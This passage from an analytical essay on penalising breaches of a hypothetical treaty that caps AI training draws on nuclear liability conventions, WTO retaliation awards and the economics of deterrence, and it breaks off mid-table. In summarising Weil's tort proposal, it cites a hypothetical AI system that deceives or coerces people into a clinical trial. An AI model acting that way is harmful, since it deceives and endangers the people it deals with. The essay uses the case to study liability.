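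Treaties on nuclear accidents deal with the same problem by capping liability. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention, the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident whether or not it was at fault, but a state may limit the amount to as little as $5 million at the 1963 gold price. A 1997 protocol raised that minimum to 300 million special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or roughly $400 million. The Paris Convention, whose members are mostly in western Europe, has required at least €700 million since 2022. Operators must have insurance or other financial security to cover their liability. Japan sets no cap, and compensation there for the 2011 Fukushima accident has run to tens of billions of dollars.

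The caps are meant to make a lawful industry insurable and to ensure that some money is available at once. Neither reason applies to a training run that the parties have agreed to forbid. With a cap, the violator would also know its maximum bill in advance. If the limit were $400 million, the penalty for a run that put $100 billion at risk would be no higher than for one that put $1 billion at risk.

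Finally, a catastrophe could prevent any compensation from being paid, even if some people survived, by destroying the governments that would claim it or the one that would owe it. A government deciding whether to start the run would know this, so a penalty that would fall due only after such a catastrophe gives it no financial reason to hold back.

### Weil's proposal to charge for the risk earlier

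Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, tries to solve this problem for companies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for a court to enforce a compensation award. Since no company will pay for such a harm, he wants courts to charge for the risk when an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals the risk. The company would pay this charge as punitive damages, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

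One of Weil's examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. The company can compensate these patients. But it had released a system that would deceive and coerce people, and it was lucky to learn this from an incident that did only limited harm. Weil would make the company pay for the patients' injuries and for the worse outcomes it risked.

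Suppose that releasing such a system carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and that one such system in ten causes a smaller accident first. In a simple version of the scheme, the court would add $100 billion to the damages after each of these accidents. Developers would pay an average of $10 billion per system, equal to the expected loss. Weil would refine this by charging most for the accidents whose prevention would most reduce the uninsurable risk.

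If only one system in a hundred caused a smaller accident before a catastrophe, the charge would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. A system that caused no smaller accident first would never trigger the charge. Weil accepts that his scheme depends on these earlier accidents. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer examines the risk before release and more money is available after an accident.

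Another obstacle is that Weil's scheme would need a substantial change in American law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the patients' injuries came to $200 million, a charge of $100 billion would be 500 times as much. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case, but Weil's charge is mostly for risks to such people.

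Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the table shows how uncertain such estimates are. Weil argues that liability is still worth using because developers know their systems better than regulators do and would look for the best precautions if they had to pay for the risk. That is a good reason to charge developers something, but it does little to help a court choose between $1 billion and $100 billion.

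If the payer were a state, some of these obstacles would disappear. American limits on punitive damages would not bind an international tribunal, and the parties could agree to a charge that general international law does not provide for. A large state can also raise far more money than a company, through taxes and borrowing. But no court could force a state to pay the way a domestic court can force a company, and the officials who approved the run would not be spending their own money. The state would have to accept both the charge and the tribunal's authority in advance.

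A treaty could also impose the charge when a forbidden run is discovered, without waiting for an accident, because the run is already a breach. If the other parties discover and prove half of all such runs, a risk valued at $10 billion would require a charge of $20 billion for each proven run. The money could go into a fund for everyone exposed to the risk, including people in states outside the treaty. The parties would still have to agree beforehand on the probability of an accident. At one in a million the charge would be $200 million, and at one in a thousand it would be $200 billion.

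## How trade arbitrators turn harm into permitted retaliation

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a country injured by a violation retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the violator's exports. It can't order the violator to pay, as a court awarding compensation would. Arbitrators calculate the limit on retaliation from the harm. By June 2022 they had set such limits in 16 disputes. The amounts ranged from C$11.3 million a year to nearly $7.5 billion, according to Vidigal's *Remedies and Compliance* (2022).

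### From a ruling to retaliation

A complaint that goes all the way passes through five steps:

1. **Ruling.** A panel decides whether the disputed measure, such as a tariff or a subsidy, breaks WTO rules. If it does, the losing government has to bring the measure into line. It owes nothing for the harm already done.
2. **Reasonable period to comply.** The loser gets time to change its law, typically about 15 months. If the two sides then disagree about whether the change is enough, a second panel decides.
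3. **Request.** If the loser still hasn't complied, the winner can negotiate for compensation, often better access for some other product. After 20 days without a deal it can ask for permission to retaliate.
4. **Arbitration on the level.** If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators set it. Nobody can appeal their decision.
5. **Authorisation.** The WTO's members give permission under a voting rule that makes approval almost automatic. The winner can then retaliate until the loser complies or the two settle.

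A government that withdraws its measure by the compliance deadline faces no penalty, however much harm the measure did while the case was running. Critics call this the "three-year free pass". Grossman and Sykes (2011), in *‘Optimal’ Retaliation in the WTO*, offer some reasons members might tolerate it. Many disputes arise from honest disagreement about what the rules mean, and some governments lack the expertise to avoid accidental breaches. But they worry that the system encourages temporary cheating.

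A forbidden training run might last only weeks, so a government with 15 months to comply could finish the run, promise not to start another and keep the model.

### Equivalent, commensurate and appropriate

The amount of retaliation depends partly on which rule the loser broke. Most breaches fall under Article 22.4 of the WTO's dispute rules, which requires retaliation "equivalent" to the harm. A separate agreement covers subsidies and has two standards of its own. It bans "prohibited" subsidies, which reward companies for exporting or for using domestic goods instead of imports, and allows "actionable" subsidies unless they hurt producers in other member countries.

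| Standard | Type of breach | How closely retaliation has to match the harm |
|---|---|---|
| "Equivalent" (Article 22.4, dispute rules) | Most breaches | It may affect as much trade as the complainant lost |
| "Commensurate" (Article 7.9, subsidies agreement) | Actionable subsidies | It has to correspond to the harm, but not to the exact dollar |
| "Appropriate" (Article 4.10, subsidies agreement) | Prohibited subsidies | It may be looser still, but not disproportionate |

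None of these words defines what counts as harm or whose harm counts. Tijmes (2013), in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that arbitrators have usually treated each standard as a ceiling related to the complainant's own losses. Retaliation above the ceiling would be punitive, which the arbitrators say WTO law forbids. They have applied this ceiling most consistently under the first two standards, but their awards under "appropriate" have varied a good deal.

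### Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies

The dispute over American cotton involved both kinds of subsidy. Grossman and Sykes put government support for US cotton from 2000 at an average of $3.55 billion a year, compared with an average crop value of $4.26 billion. Brazil, a competing exporter, began its case in 2002 and won before the panel in 2004 and on appeal in 2005. The United States changed some of the programmes, but a second panel found in 2007 that it had not done enough. The arbitrators did not set the level of retaliation until August 2009.

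The arbitrators dealt with the prohibited subsidies first. One programme had paid American users and exporters of American cotton. The United States had to end it by 1 July 2005 but didn't repeal it until August 2006, and Brazil asked for a one-off $350 million in retaliation, based on what the programme had paid out in the meantime. The arbitrators allowed none of it, because they saw no basis for retaliating against a measure that no longer existed. Tijmes objects that this gives losing governments a reason to ignore the deadline, since they can comply late without facing retaliation.

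The other programme was still running. The US government guaranteed loans to foreign buyers of American farm products, which made their credit cheaper and let some buyers borrow who otherwise couldn't have. Brazil's request and the arbitrators' award had the same three parts (in millions of dollars a year):

| Part of the harm | Brazil's request | Award |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheaper credit | 237.4 | 25.3 |
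| Extra exports to creditworthy borrowers | 62.3 | 41.3 |
| Exports to borrowers who were not creditworthy | 855.0 | 80.8 |
| **Total** | **1,154.7** | **147.4** |

Brazil had counted the effects of the guarantees worldwide. The arbitrators accepted that lost sales and lower prices both hurt other producers, but they counted only the harm to Brazil. They multiplied the total effect in export markets by Brazil's market share, then added the full effect in Brazil's home market.

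The actionable subsidies paid American farmers when cotton prices fell below a target. Farmers grew more cotton as a result, which pushed down the world price. The arbitrators estimated the damage by using a computer model to simulate the world cotton market without the subsidies.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a foreign farmer sells 100 bales at $10 each, but without the subsidies would have sold 110 bales at $11. The farmer loses $1 on each of the 100 bales, or $100, and the ten missing bales would have brought in another $110, so the arbitrators' method puts the harm at $210. But growing those ten bales would have cost about $105 in labour, land and other resources, which can now go to another use. The farmer's true loss is therefore about $105, half the arbitrators' figure. Grossman and Sykes see no theoretical reason to count the saved resources as harm, although the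 arbitrators thought the treaty's wording was broad enough to allow it.

The arbitrators estimated the harm to all producers outside the United States at about $3 billion a year. Brazil had roughly 5% of the market, so its share came to $147.3 million. The award for the loan guarantees raised Brazil's permitted retaliation to nearly $300 million a year.

Brazil also argued for tougher measures that would induce the United States to comply. The arbitrators refused, holding that permission to retaliate should create the pressure to comply and that they had no power to exaggerate the amount.

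### Retaliating in another sector

Tariffs also hurt the country that imposes them, because its own consumers and factories pay more. Under WTO rules, a country that wins a dispute should first retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred, and then in other sectors under the same agreement. If neither is practicable or effective and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend its obligations under a different agreement, which is known as cross-retaliation. For example, a country that has lost cotton sales might stop protecting the violator's patents.

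Brazil wanted to be able to retaliate against American intellectual property. It imported $18.7 billion of American goods a year, but the arbitrators accepted that tariffs on machinery, industrial inputs and some consumer goods would do Brazil too much harm. They concluded that it could retaliate on up to $410 million of other goods. It could turn to intellectual property only if the retaliation it was allowed exceeded that amount.

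The arbitrators' formula let the limit on retaliation rise with American spending. In March 2010, Brazil announced retaliation worth about $829 million a year, including about $240 million outside trade in goods, but never carried it out. The United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and it kept the main payments to its own farmers until Congress rewrote the farm law in 2014. It then paid a final $300 million to end the dispute. WTO arbitrators could not have ordered these payments, but as Grossman and Sykes note, a violator is free to offer cash. The yearly sum was about 4% of average US support for cotton, so the United States could keep its programmes for several years at a modest price.

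If a treaty capped AI training, retaliation in the same sector would mean letting the injured party exceed the cap too, which would add to the danger the treaty exists to prevent. Almost any retaliation would therefore have to be cross-retaliation, through trade, finance or access to chips.

### When arbitrators allowed more

In two earlier cases on prohibited subsidies, arbitrators allowed the complainant to retaliate by more. In *US–Foreign Sales Corporations* (2002), the European Communities, now the European Union (EU), challenged a tax break for American exporters. The arbitrators let the European Communities retaliate by the full value of the subsidy, $4.04 billion a year, even though exporters in other countries had suffered too. Tijmes explains that no other member had asked for permission to retaliate, and that the arbitrators thought the full amount would help bring about prompt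 compliance. If another member applied later, arbitrators would have to consider dividing the amount.

The following year, Brazil sought to retaliate over Canada's cheap credit for buyers of its aircraft. Because Canada said openly that it would not withdraw the subsidy, the arbitrators raised the amount of retaliation allowed by 20%, from about $206 million to $247.7 million. They admitted that they had not derived the 20% from a scientific formula. Tijmes finds the award inconsistent because the arbitrators had already calculated an "appropriate" amount and said that the need to induce compliance couldn't justify exceeding it.

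The size of an award depends far more on whose harm the arbitrators count than on whether they increase it by 20%. Brazil's award for the actionable US cotton subsidies was $147 million, and a 20% increase would have raised it to about $177 million. If Brazil could have retaliated for the harm to every producer outside the United States, the award would have been about $3 billion.

### Rebalancing a bargain or forcing compliance

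Lawyers and economists still disagree about what retaliation is for. Some think it rebalances a bargain, so if one country takes back a trade benefit, the other may take back a benefit of the same value. Others think it exists to make the violator comply, so its size should depend on what would achieve that.

*Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) traces the disagreement to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on which the WTO builds. Clair Wilcox, who chaired the negotiations, wrote in 1949 that the negotiators saw retaliation as a way to restore a balance of benefits, but he predicted that it would work as a penalty in practice. GATT members authorised retaliation only once, in 1952, when they allowed the Netherlands to limit imports of American wheat flour to 60,000 tons a year because of US restrictions on dairy products. The Netherlands never used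 the permission. Over the next decade, GATT panels came to treat retaliation as a last resort after a government had failed to comply.

Permanent rebalancing has an awkward precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States raised several tariffs to make up for lost chicken sales to West Germany, and one of them, a 25% tariff on light trucks, is still in force.

Rebalancing requires arbitrators to measure harm well, but Spamann (2006), in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, argues that their figures are arbitrary. He doubts that equal effects on trade are a sensible aim. He also finds that arbitrators define those effects differently for the breach and for the retaliation, and that they add up amounts that don't measure the same thing. His main charge is that they miscalculate the harm badly. He suggests, as a provocation, that they may be splitting the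 difference between the two sides. The later cotton award doesn't fit that suggestion. Brazil got $147.4 million for the loan guarantees, while halfway between its request and nothing would have been about $577 million.

Grossman and Sykes ask what it would take to do the job properly, which in their analysis means restoring the injured country's welfare. They treat the harm to Brazil as a loss on its terms of trade, the prices it gets for exports compared with the prices it pays for imports. In the simplest case, with no Brazilian subsidies and equal weight on everyone's gains, retaliation makes up for a small breach when:

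cotton exports × fall in the cotton price = car imports × fall in the price paid to American carmakers

Suppose Brazil exports a million tonnes of cotton and American subsidies lower the price by $50 a tonne, so Brazil loses $50 million. If it imports 100,000 American cars, it can recover the $50 million with a tariff that makes the carmakers cut their price by $500 a car. This works only if Brazil keeps importing the cars. Governments often retaliate with tariffs so high that imports stop, in which case they gain nothing from cheaper imports and usually end up worse off.

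Arbitrators usually set retaliation so that each side loses the same value of trade. Grossman and Sykes show that this restores Brazil's welfare only if American car exports respond to price as strongly as Brazilian cotton exports do, and there is no reason to expect that. A better calculation would require knowing how much the Brazilian government values its farmers' income compared with its consumers' income and its own revenue, which nobody can observe. Grossman and Sykes conclude that arbitrators can't restore lost welfare very accurately, though they find weak support for matching trade losses as a rough approximation.

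Tijmes thinks the case law makes more sense if we separate the right to retaliate, the amount and the choice of targets. The right exists so that members can press the violator to comply. The amount mostly follows rebalancing. But the winner has great freedom to choose its targets, so it can aim at the industries most likely to lobby their government to comply. On this reading, Brazil's $300 million might put more pressure on Washington than the same sum spread over all American exports.

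Vidigal thinks it is a mistake to judge retaliation as a form of compensation. Complainants want the offending measure removed. They often agree to delays, and those that do retaliate choose punishing tariffs on politically powerful industries, although small tariffs on many goods would raise more revenue. He argues that retaliation works best as a threat. Once it begins, the violator's government has usually decided that it can tolerate the harm, and giving in would look weak. The long procedure helps because a country can threaten to retaliate while it waits for permission, before its own tariffs hurt its economy.

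This answers part of Spamann's criticism, since a threat can work even if nobody can justify the exact figure behind it. But the figure can't be trivial. In 2007, Antigua won the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year against American restrictions on online gambling. It never used the right, and the United States didn't change its conduct.

### How often losing governments comply

By the end of 2019, WTO members had started 535 disputes, and panels had issued reports in 205. Only 14 had reached arbitration over the amount of retaliation. Vidigal infers that more than 90% ended in compliance or a settlement before such arbitration. This is encouraging, but the evidence is indirect. A dissatisfied winner may also give up because it is too small to retaliate or the case has become too expensive, and such a dispute would look like a success in these figures.

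The 16 disputes in which members had authorised retaliation by June 2022 give a more detailed picture of the hard cases:

- In three, the loser changed its conduct to the winner's satisfaction before any retaliation began. In another three, including *Foreign Sales Corporations*, it did so afterwards.
- Two ended in other settlements. One was the cotton case, and the other was the dispute over hormone-treated beef.
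- In the gambling case nothing changed, and in a dispute over washing machines the United States complied only in part.
- Four concerned aircraft subsidies. Brazil and Canada each won permission and reached an unspoken truce, while the United States and the EU each retaliated against the other.
- Two were Chinese cases against the United States, which the wider tariff war between them had made largely irrelevant.

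Winners retaliated in six of the 16 disputes. The losing government complied in three of those six, and in three of the ten where the winner did not retaliate. This seems to contradict the claim that threatening retaliation works better than retaliating, but the comparison leaves out every dispute in which the threat worked early enough to avoid arbitration. Vidigal's argument relies mainly on those disputes, and nobody knows how many governments complied in them because they feared retaliation, since some may have complied simply because they had lost.

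### WTO adjudication since 2019

The United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, leaving it unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which prevents the ruling from taking effect and the winner from asking for permission to retaliate.

To get around the problem, the EU, China and several dozen other members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration. The United States has not joined. In July 2025, arbitrators under this arrangement decided an appeal by the EU in its case against China over court orders in patent disputes.

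Governments have also gone back to retaliating without a ruling. The trade deal the United States and China signed in 2020 lets either side do so if talks between officials fail. When arbitrators let China retaliate against $3.6 billion of American trade in 2019, the two countries already had extra tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of each other's trade. A training cap would depend on these two governments, so its drafters can't assume both would wait for an arbitrator.

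### Why lost trade is a poor measure of lost safety

If a treaty copied the WTO's method, arbitrators would value a forbidden training run by the sales that other countries lost because of it. Suppose a government secretly trains a dangerous model and keeps it for military use, creating a risk of catastrophe with an expected loss of $10 billion. The permitted retaliation would be zero, because no other country loses any exports. But if a company goes slightly over the treaty's cap and sells a harmless model that takes $2 billion of business from foreign rivals, arbitrators would permit $2 billion of retaliation.

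Measuring the risk directly would be even harder, because a tribunal on AI would have no data like the prices and market shares that trade arbitrators can look up. Spamann considers the arbitrators' results arbitrary even with that data.

One detail of the cotton award does apply to AI agreements. A subsidy counts as harmful only if it lowers prices "significantly", and the United States argued that Brazil should be able to retaliate only for the part of the price fall above that threshold. The arbitrators counted the whole fall. Arbitrators would face the same choice if a treaty capped training at 10^24 FLOP and a run reached 1.1 × 10^24. They could assess the danger of the finished model or only the effect of the training above the cap. For a deliberate breach, the whole model is the better basis, since all of the training contributed to what it can do.

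### When only some of the victims act

The cotton arbitrators had good reason to limit Brazil to its own losses. If ten countries could each retaliate for the whole harm, the violator would face ten times the harm it had done. But under this limit, the violator faces too little retaliation when most victims don't bring cases. Brazil's share of the harm was 5%, so if no other country brought a case, the United States faced no retaliation for the other 95%. Grossman and Sykes acknowledge in a footnote that the penalty for breach is too low when some injured countries lack the resources to complain or the means to retaliate.

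Many countries do lack them. Every member that has taken a WTO dispute to the retaliation stage belongs to the G20 group of large economies, except Antigua, Ecuador and Chile.

The gap could be wider for AI, because a dangerous model threatens people everywhere. Suppose China breaks the cap, and arbitrators put the worldwide harm at $10 billion and divide it among countries by population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it could impose about $400 million in retaliation. The rest of the retaliation would depend on well over a hundred other governments. Many of them trade too little with China to hurt it, or would be afraid to try, and those outside the treaty would have no right to complain.

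*Foreign Sales Corporations* suggests that a treaty body could solve this problem by assessing the worldwide harm once and capping total retaliation at that amount. The parties willing to retaliate could use the full amount between them, and the body would divide it again if others joined later. The violator would then face the same total whether two or fifty countries retaliated, provided the two traded enough with it to impose that total.

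## Calculating a penalty that deters

To deter a breach, drafters have to estimate what the violator hopes to gain and work out how large a penalty would make the attempt not worth the risk. Economists have used this method for ordinary crime since the 1960s, and it needs only a few changes for a treaty. Trade arbitrators use a different starting point, the victims' losses.

### The basic rule

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) argues that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money some other way. In this account, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

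Suppose a government is weighing up a forbidden training run. The gain from breach is G, the detection probability is p and the penalty is S. If the government goes ahead, it gains G and pays S only when the others catch it, so on average it ends up with G − pS. If it complies, it gains and pays nothing. It therefore has no reason to breach when pS is at least as large as G, which means:

S ≥ G / p

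In the first example, this rule gave a penalty of just over 20 for a gain of 10 and a detection probability of one-half.

The rule assumes that the government cares only about its average result. In that case, as Becker shows, only the product of p and S matters, and doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. A government that dislikes risk would find a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 worse than an even chance of losing 20, though the average loss is 10 in both cases, while a government that likes risk would prefer the one-in-a-hundred chance.

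The rule also assumes that nobody punishes the innocent. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence, because someone who may have to pay anyway has less to lose by offending. Suppose the other parties sometimes mistake a lawful data centre for a secret one, so a complying state still has a 0.1 chance of paying the penalty. Breaching raises that chance to 0.5, an increase of only 0.4, so the penalty has to be 10 / 0.4, or 25.

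### Adjusting for collection and delay

A violator may not bear the whole penalty. People who owe fines move money to relatives or offshore accounts, and a state under a trade embargo can buy through third countries. If the violator bears only a fraction c of the penalty S, the rule becomes S ≥ G / (pc). When c is 0.8, the penalty in the first example rises from 20 to 25.

Drafters can also penalise violators who lie about their wealth to avoid paying a fine. Polinsky and Shavell would set the fine for lying at the original fine divided by the chance that an audit exposes the lie. If a violator owes 25 and audits expose one false claim in four, the fine for a false claim is 100. But once a penalty exceeds everything others can take from the violator, raising it further is pointless because they cannot collect any more.

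Delay also weakens the penalty. Nagin observes in *Deterrence* that offenders always benefit from putting off a fine, because they can use the money in the meantime. Delaying other punishments doesn't always benefit them, because some people would rather get those over with. Suppose a government values a loss one year away at 90% of the same loss today. If the penalty takes effect three years after the breach, each unit of it counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, of a unit imposed today. The table adds each adjustment to the ones above it.

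| What the drafters allow for | Smallest penalty that removes the profit |
|---|---:|
| The gain alone, with certain detection | 10.0 |
| The others prove only half of all breaches | 20.0 |
| The violator escapes a fifth of the penalty | 25.0 |
| The penalty takes effect after three years | 34.3 |
| An innocent party has a one-in-ten chance of paying | 42.9 |

None of these assumptions is extreme, yet together they more than quadruple the penalty. Charging interest can cancel the effect of delay, and for this government the rate would need to be about 11% a year. But the officials who decide may be more impatient than their treasury. A minister who values next year's losses at half of today's would count a penalty three years away at one-eighth of its amount, which would raise the penalty in the last row of the table to 250.

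All these figures still assume that the violator keeps its gain even when caught.

### Penalties based on harm

Much of the literature on law enforcement recommends a penalty of H / p, the harm divided by the probability of detection, which is the formula Posner and Sykes apply to treaties. It goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham. *Deterrence and Damages* calls it the "multiplier principle," under which the penalty is four times the harm if one violation in four is punished. Polinsky and Shavell add the cost of imposing the penalty, since the violator caused that too.

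Suppose two governments are each considering a banned training run that would do 40 in harm, and that the other parties would prove half of such breaches. A penalty based on harm would be 40 / 0.5, or 80, which costs a violator 40 on average. The first government would gain 30 from the run, so it would expect to lose 10 and would comply. The second would gain 60, so it would expect to keep 20 and would go ahead. To deter the second government as well, the penalty would have to exceed 60 / 0.5, or 120.

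Polinsky and Shavell would welcome the second government's breach as efficient because they count an offender's gains as part of the general welfare. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubts that societies do this and asks for evidence that they place any positive value on what a murderer or arsonist gains from the crime. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, accept that a society that ignored such gains would want more, possibly complete, deterrence.

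Whether the gain should count depends on the kind of gain. If a forbidden model found a cure for a disease, people everywhere might benefit. A military lead is valuable mainly because rivals are behind, so most of what one side gains the other loses, and a full measure of the harm would include that loss. In either case, parties that prohibit a run outright have already decided that a large gain doesn't excuse it, so they need a penalty of G / p, calculated for the party with the most to gain.

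If the harm exceeds what any party would gain, a penalty set by the harm-based formula also deters every party, but it may be far larger than it needs to be.

### What happens when someone underestimates the gain

*Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) identifies a serious weakness in penalties based on gain. Suppose an act would bring someone $1,000, but the court estimates the gain at $950 and sets the penalty at that amount. The offender would still profit by $50 and so goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the court bases the penalty on the harm instead, it can make a large mistake and still set a penalty well above $1,000.

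They illustrate this with a million imaginary people whose possible gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. If courts measure everything correctly, the net benefit to society is $16.665 million, because people commit only the acts whose gains exceed their harms. With errors of up to $1 in measuring both gain and harm, the net benefit falls by 32% when courts base penalties on gain, but by less than 1% when they base them on harm. Even with errors of up to $25 in measuring harm, it falls by only 4% when courts base penalties on harm.

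This argument is strong when someone can measure the harm to within about 25%. For a dangerous training run, reasonable estimates of the chance of catastrophe can differ by a factor of 10,000, and an arbitrator who picked a low one could easily value the harm below the violator's gain. The penalty would then be too small to deter, just like one based on an underestimated gain.

Near the end of their article, Polinsky and Shavell also mention the remedy of adding enough to the estimated gain to be fairly sure of covering any underestimate. If drafters think a run is worth 10 to the violator but it could be worth 15, they should divide 15 by the detection probability, p. If p is one-half, the penalty is 30 instead of 20. A penalty set a little too high does much less harm than one set a little too low, which loses all of the deterrence. An excessive penalty for pollution may close a useful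 factory, but parties to a treaty that bans a run do not want to encourage the run. An excessive penalty mainly harms parties that the others wrongly accuse.

### Grading the penalties

The penalty for a small breach has to be lower than the penalty for a large one, so that an offender always has more to lose by going further. Economists call this marginal deterrence. Attaching the highest penalty to every breach would remove it. Stigler gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars and may as well steal $5,000.

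Suppose a government could gain 14 from a training run slightly above the cap or 20 from a much larger one, and the other parties would have a 50% chance of proving either violation. If the treaty sets a penalty of 24 for any run above the cap, the expected penalty is 12 for either run. The government would expect a net gain of 2 from the smaller run and 8 from the larger one, so it chooses the larger one.

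Applying G / p to each run separately gives penalties of 28 and 40. Adding a margin might raise them to 30 and 44, and neither run would then be profitable. Grading the penalties also helps if the drafters have underestimated the gains. If each run is worth 4 more than they thought, the government expects a profit of 3 from the small run (18 − 15) and 2 from the large one (24 − 22), so it still breaches the treaty but has a reason to stop at the small run.

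Stigler's general condition is that the expected penalty has to rise at least as fast as the gain. This matters most for a party that has already broken the rules. If a company is at 1.1 times the cap, each further day of training should add more to its penalty than that day is worth to the company. If it already faces the maximum, the penalty gives it no reason to stop training.

Grading becomes difficult when the other parties can impose only a limited penalty, say 30. The large run then carries an average penalty of 15 and yields a profit of 5. To make the small run at least as attractive, they would have to lower its penalty to 18, which also leaves a profit of 5. But deterring the small run takes a penalty of at least 28, so they can't both deter small breaches and steer a determined violator away from large ones. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) describe this conflict and suggest getting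 round it by putting more effort into detecting the more serious offence. If inspectors raised the chance of proving the large run from 50% to 70%, a penalty of 30 would cost the violator 21 on average, more than the gain of 20. The penalty for the small run could then stay above 28.

Detection probabilities differ between breaches, because a large secret run needs more chips and electricity than a small one. *Deterrence and Damages* warns that it matters whether courts calculate the multiplier case by case or from an average. Suppose the other parties can prove one small run in ten and one large run in two, but use the average probability of 30% for both. Under the harm-based formula, every violator would owe 3.3 times the harm. On average, a violator with a small run would pay only a third of the harm, and one with a large run would pay 1.7 times the harm. Calculating each multiplier separately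 corrects this, but the listed penalty for a small hidden run may then be higher than that for a large one. That would look absurd in a treaty, so drafters may do better to penalise the concealment separately.

A violator can also reduce its risk by breaching less often. If each training run has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the other parties have a 41% chance of discovering at least one of five runs. Stigler points out that this gives criminals a strong reason to try rarely and for large sums. A government would likewise do one large run instead of several smaller ones, which is another reason to make the penalty rise steeply with the size of the run.

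A violator that confesses should pay slightly less than it would expect to pay by staying silent. If it faces a penalty of 44 with a probability of one-half, it expects to pay 22, so an offer of 21 should be enough to make it come forward. Nobody can profit by breaching and then confessing, because 21 is still more than the gain of 20. Polinsky and Shavell favor such offers because they save the cost of an investigation and may allow someone to limit the damage. If thieves could copy a model, an early warning might be worth more than the penalty.

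### Does certainty deter more than severity?

Under the basic rule, the cheapest way to deter is to catch few offenders and punish them very heavily, because inspectors cost money and writing a higher penalty into a treaty does not. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture. A treaty on AI could do the same, with a handful of inspectors and a penalty of a hundred times the gain.

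The evidence from crime is against relying on harsher penalties to deter breaches. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by NIJ, the research agency of the US Justice Department, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly" more powerful deterrent than the punishment. Nagin, whose reviews that summary relies on, makes the narrower claim that the certainty of apprehension deters. He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing.

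Three studies found no clear effect from harsher punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with criminal records, but gun killings fell no faster than in comparable cities. In Florida, where young people face adult courts from the age of 18, researchers found that offending barely dropped at that birthday. In a national survey, young men who reached the age for adult courts thought a jail sentence for car theft was 5.2 percentage points more likely than before, but there was no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing.

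The other two studies found that punishment can work. One examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction brought 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The cost of the extra prison years was probably much greater than the benefit. The other study, a randomised trial, found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made many people pay their overdue court fines. Nagin concludes that a penalty has to be unpleasant enough to matter, but that making a long sentence longer adds little deterrence.

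Durlauf and Nagin tentatively favour moving money from prisons to policing. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review for a US project on strategic deterrence, ranks certainty of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by speed and then severity, but finds that all three effects are often weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in the perceived risk of drug use explained about 5% of the differences in use. Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk of punishment below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If anything similar holds for governments, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 would deter far less than the formula predicts.

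Deterrence depends on the risk that people perceive. According to research that Tyler cites, a publicised crackdown on drunk driving reduced the offence until drivers realised that their chance of getting caught was still low. Inspectors who never find a breach could lose their deterrent effect in the same way.

### From offenders to governments

These studies are about individuals, mostly people at risk of prison. How far they apply to governments depends on why severity has so little effect. Becker's explanation is that offenders like risk. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) suggest that the first years in prison may be the worst, and that criminals care little about the distant future, so a longer sentence deters less than its length suggests. Neither explanation obviously fits a government. A government can have analysts compare penalties, and an embargo that costs twice as much is likely to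 hurt about twice as much. Tyler notes that deterrence works for crimes committed for money but not for those committed in anger, and a training run that takes months of planning is more like a crime committed for money. Severity may therefore matter more to governments than to the people in these studies.

Another explanation applies better to governments. Nagin thinks an arrest may hurt mainly because family, friends and employers react to it, whatever the court later decides. Similarly, a government caught conducting a secret training run could lose trust and trading partners before anyone had agreed on a penalty. Ministers can also discount a distant penalty as heavily as criminals do, particularly if they doubt that the other parties would impose it.

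There is less evidence about companies. Tyler and a colleague found that both rewards and sanctions affected whether the employees they studied followed the rules. Other workplace studies have found that rewards have the stronger effect. A treaty could reward its members with something they value, such as access to advanced chips, but only as long as they comply.

The WTO disputes involve governments, but the tariffs and subsidies in them are public, so those cases can't show how a government responds to a change in its chance of being caught. Without better evidence, drafters should spend on detection first. The formula supports this as long as inspections are affordable, because doubling the probability of detection halves the penalty needed, and a smaller penalty is easier to collect. Drafters should then set the penalty high enough to cover the gain from a breach, but they should not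 expect a tenfold increase to make up for having too few inspectors.

### When there is no court

The calculation so far assumes that someone imposes S. Two powerful states may have no court that can do so, but each can stop cooperating with the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, gives the condition under which that threat is enough to deter a breach.

In this example, two states decide each year whether to keep to a training cap. The table gives the benefit to each, with state A's first.

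| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| **A complies** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
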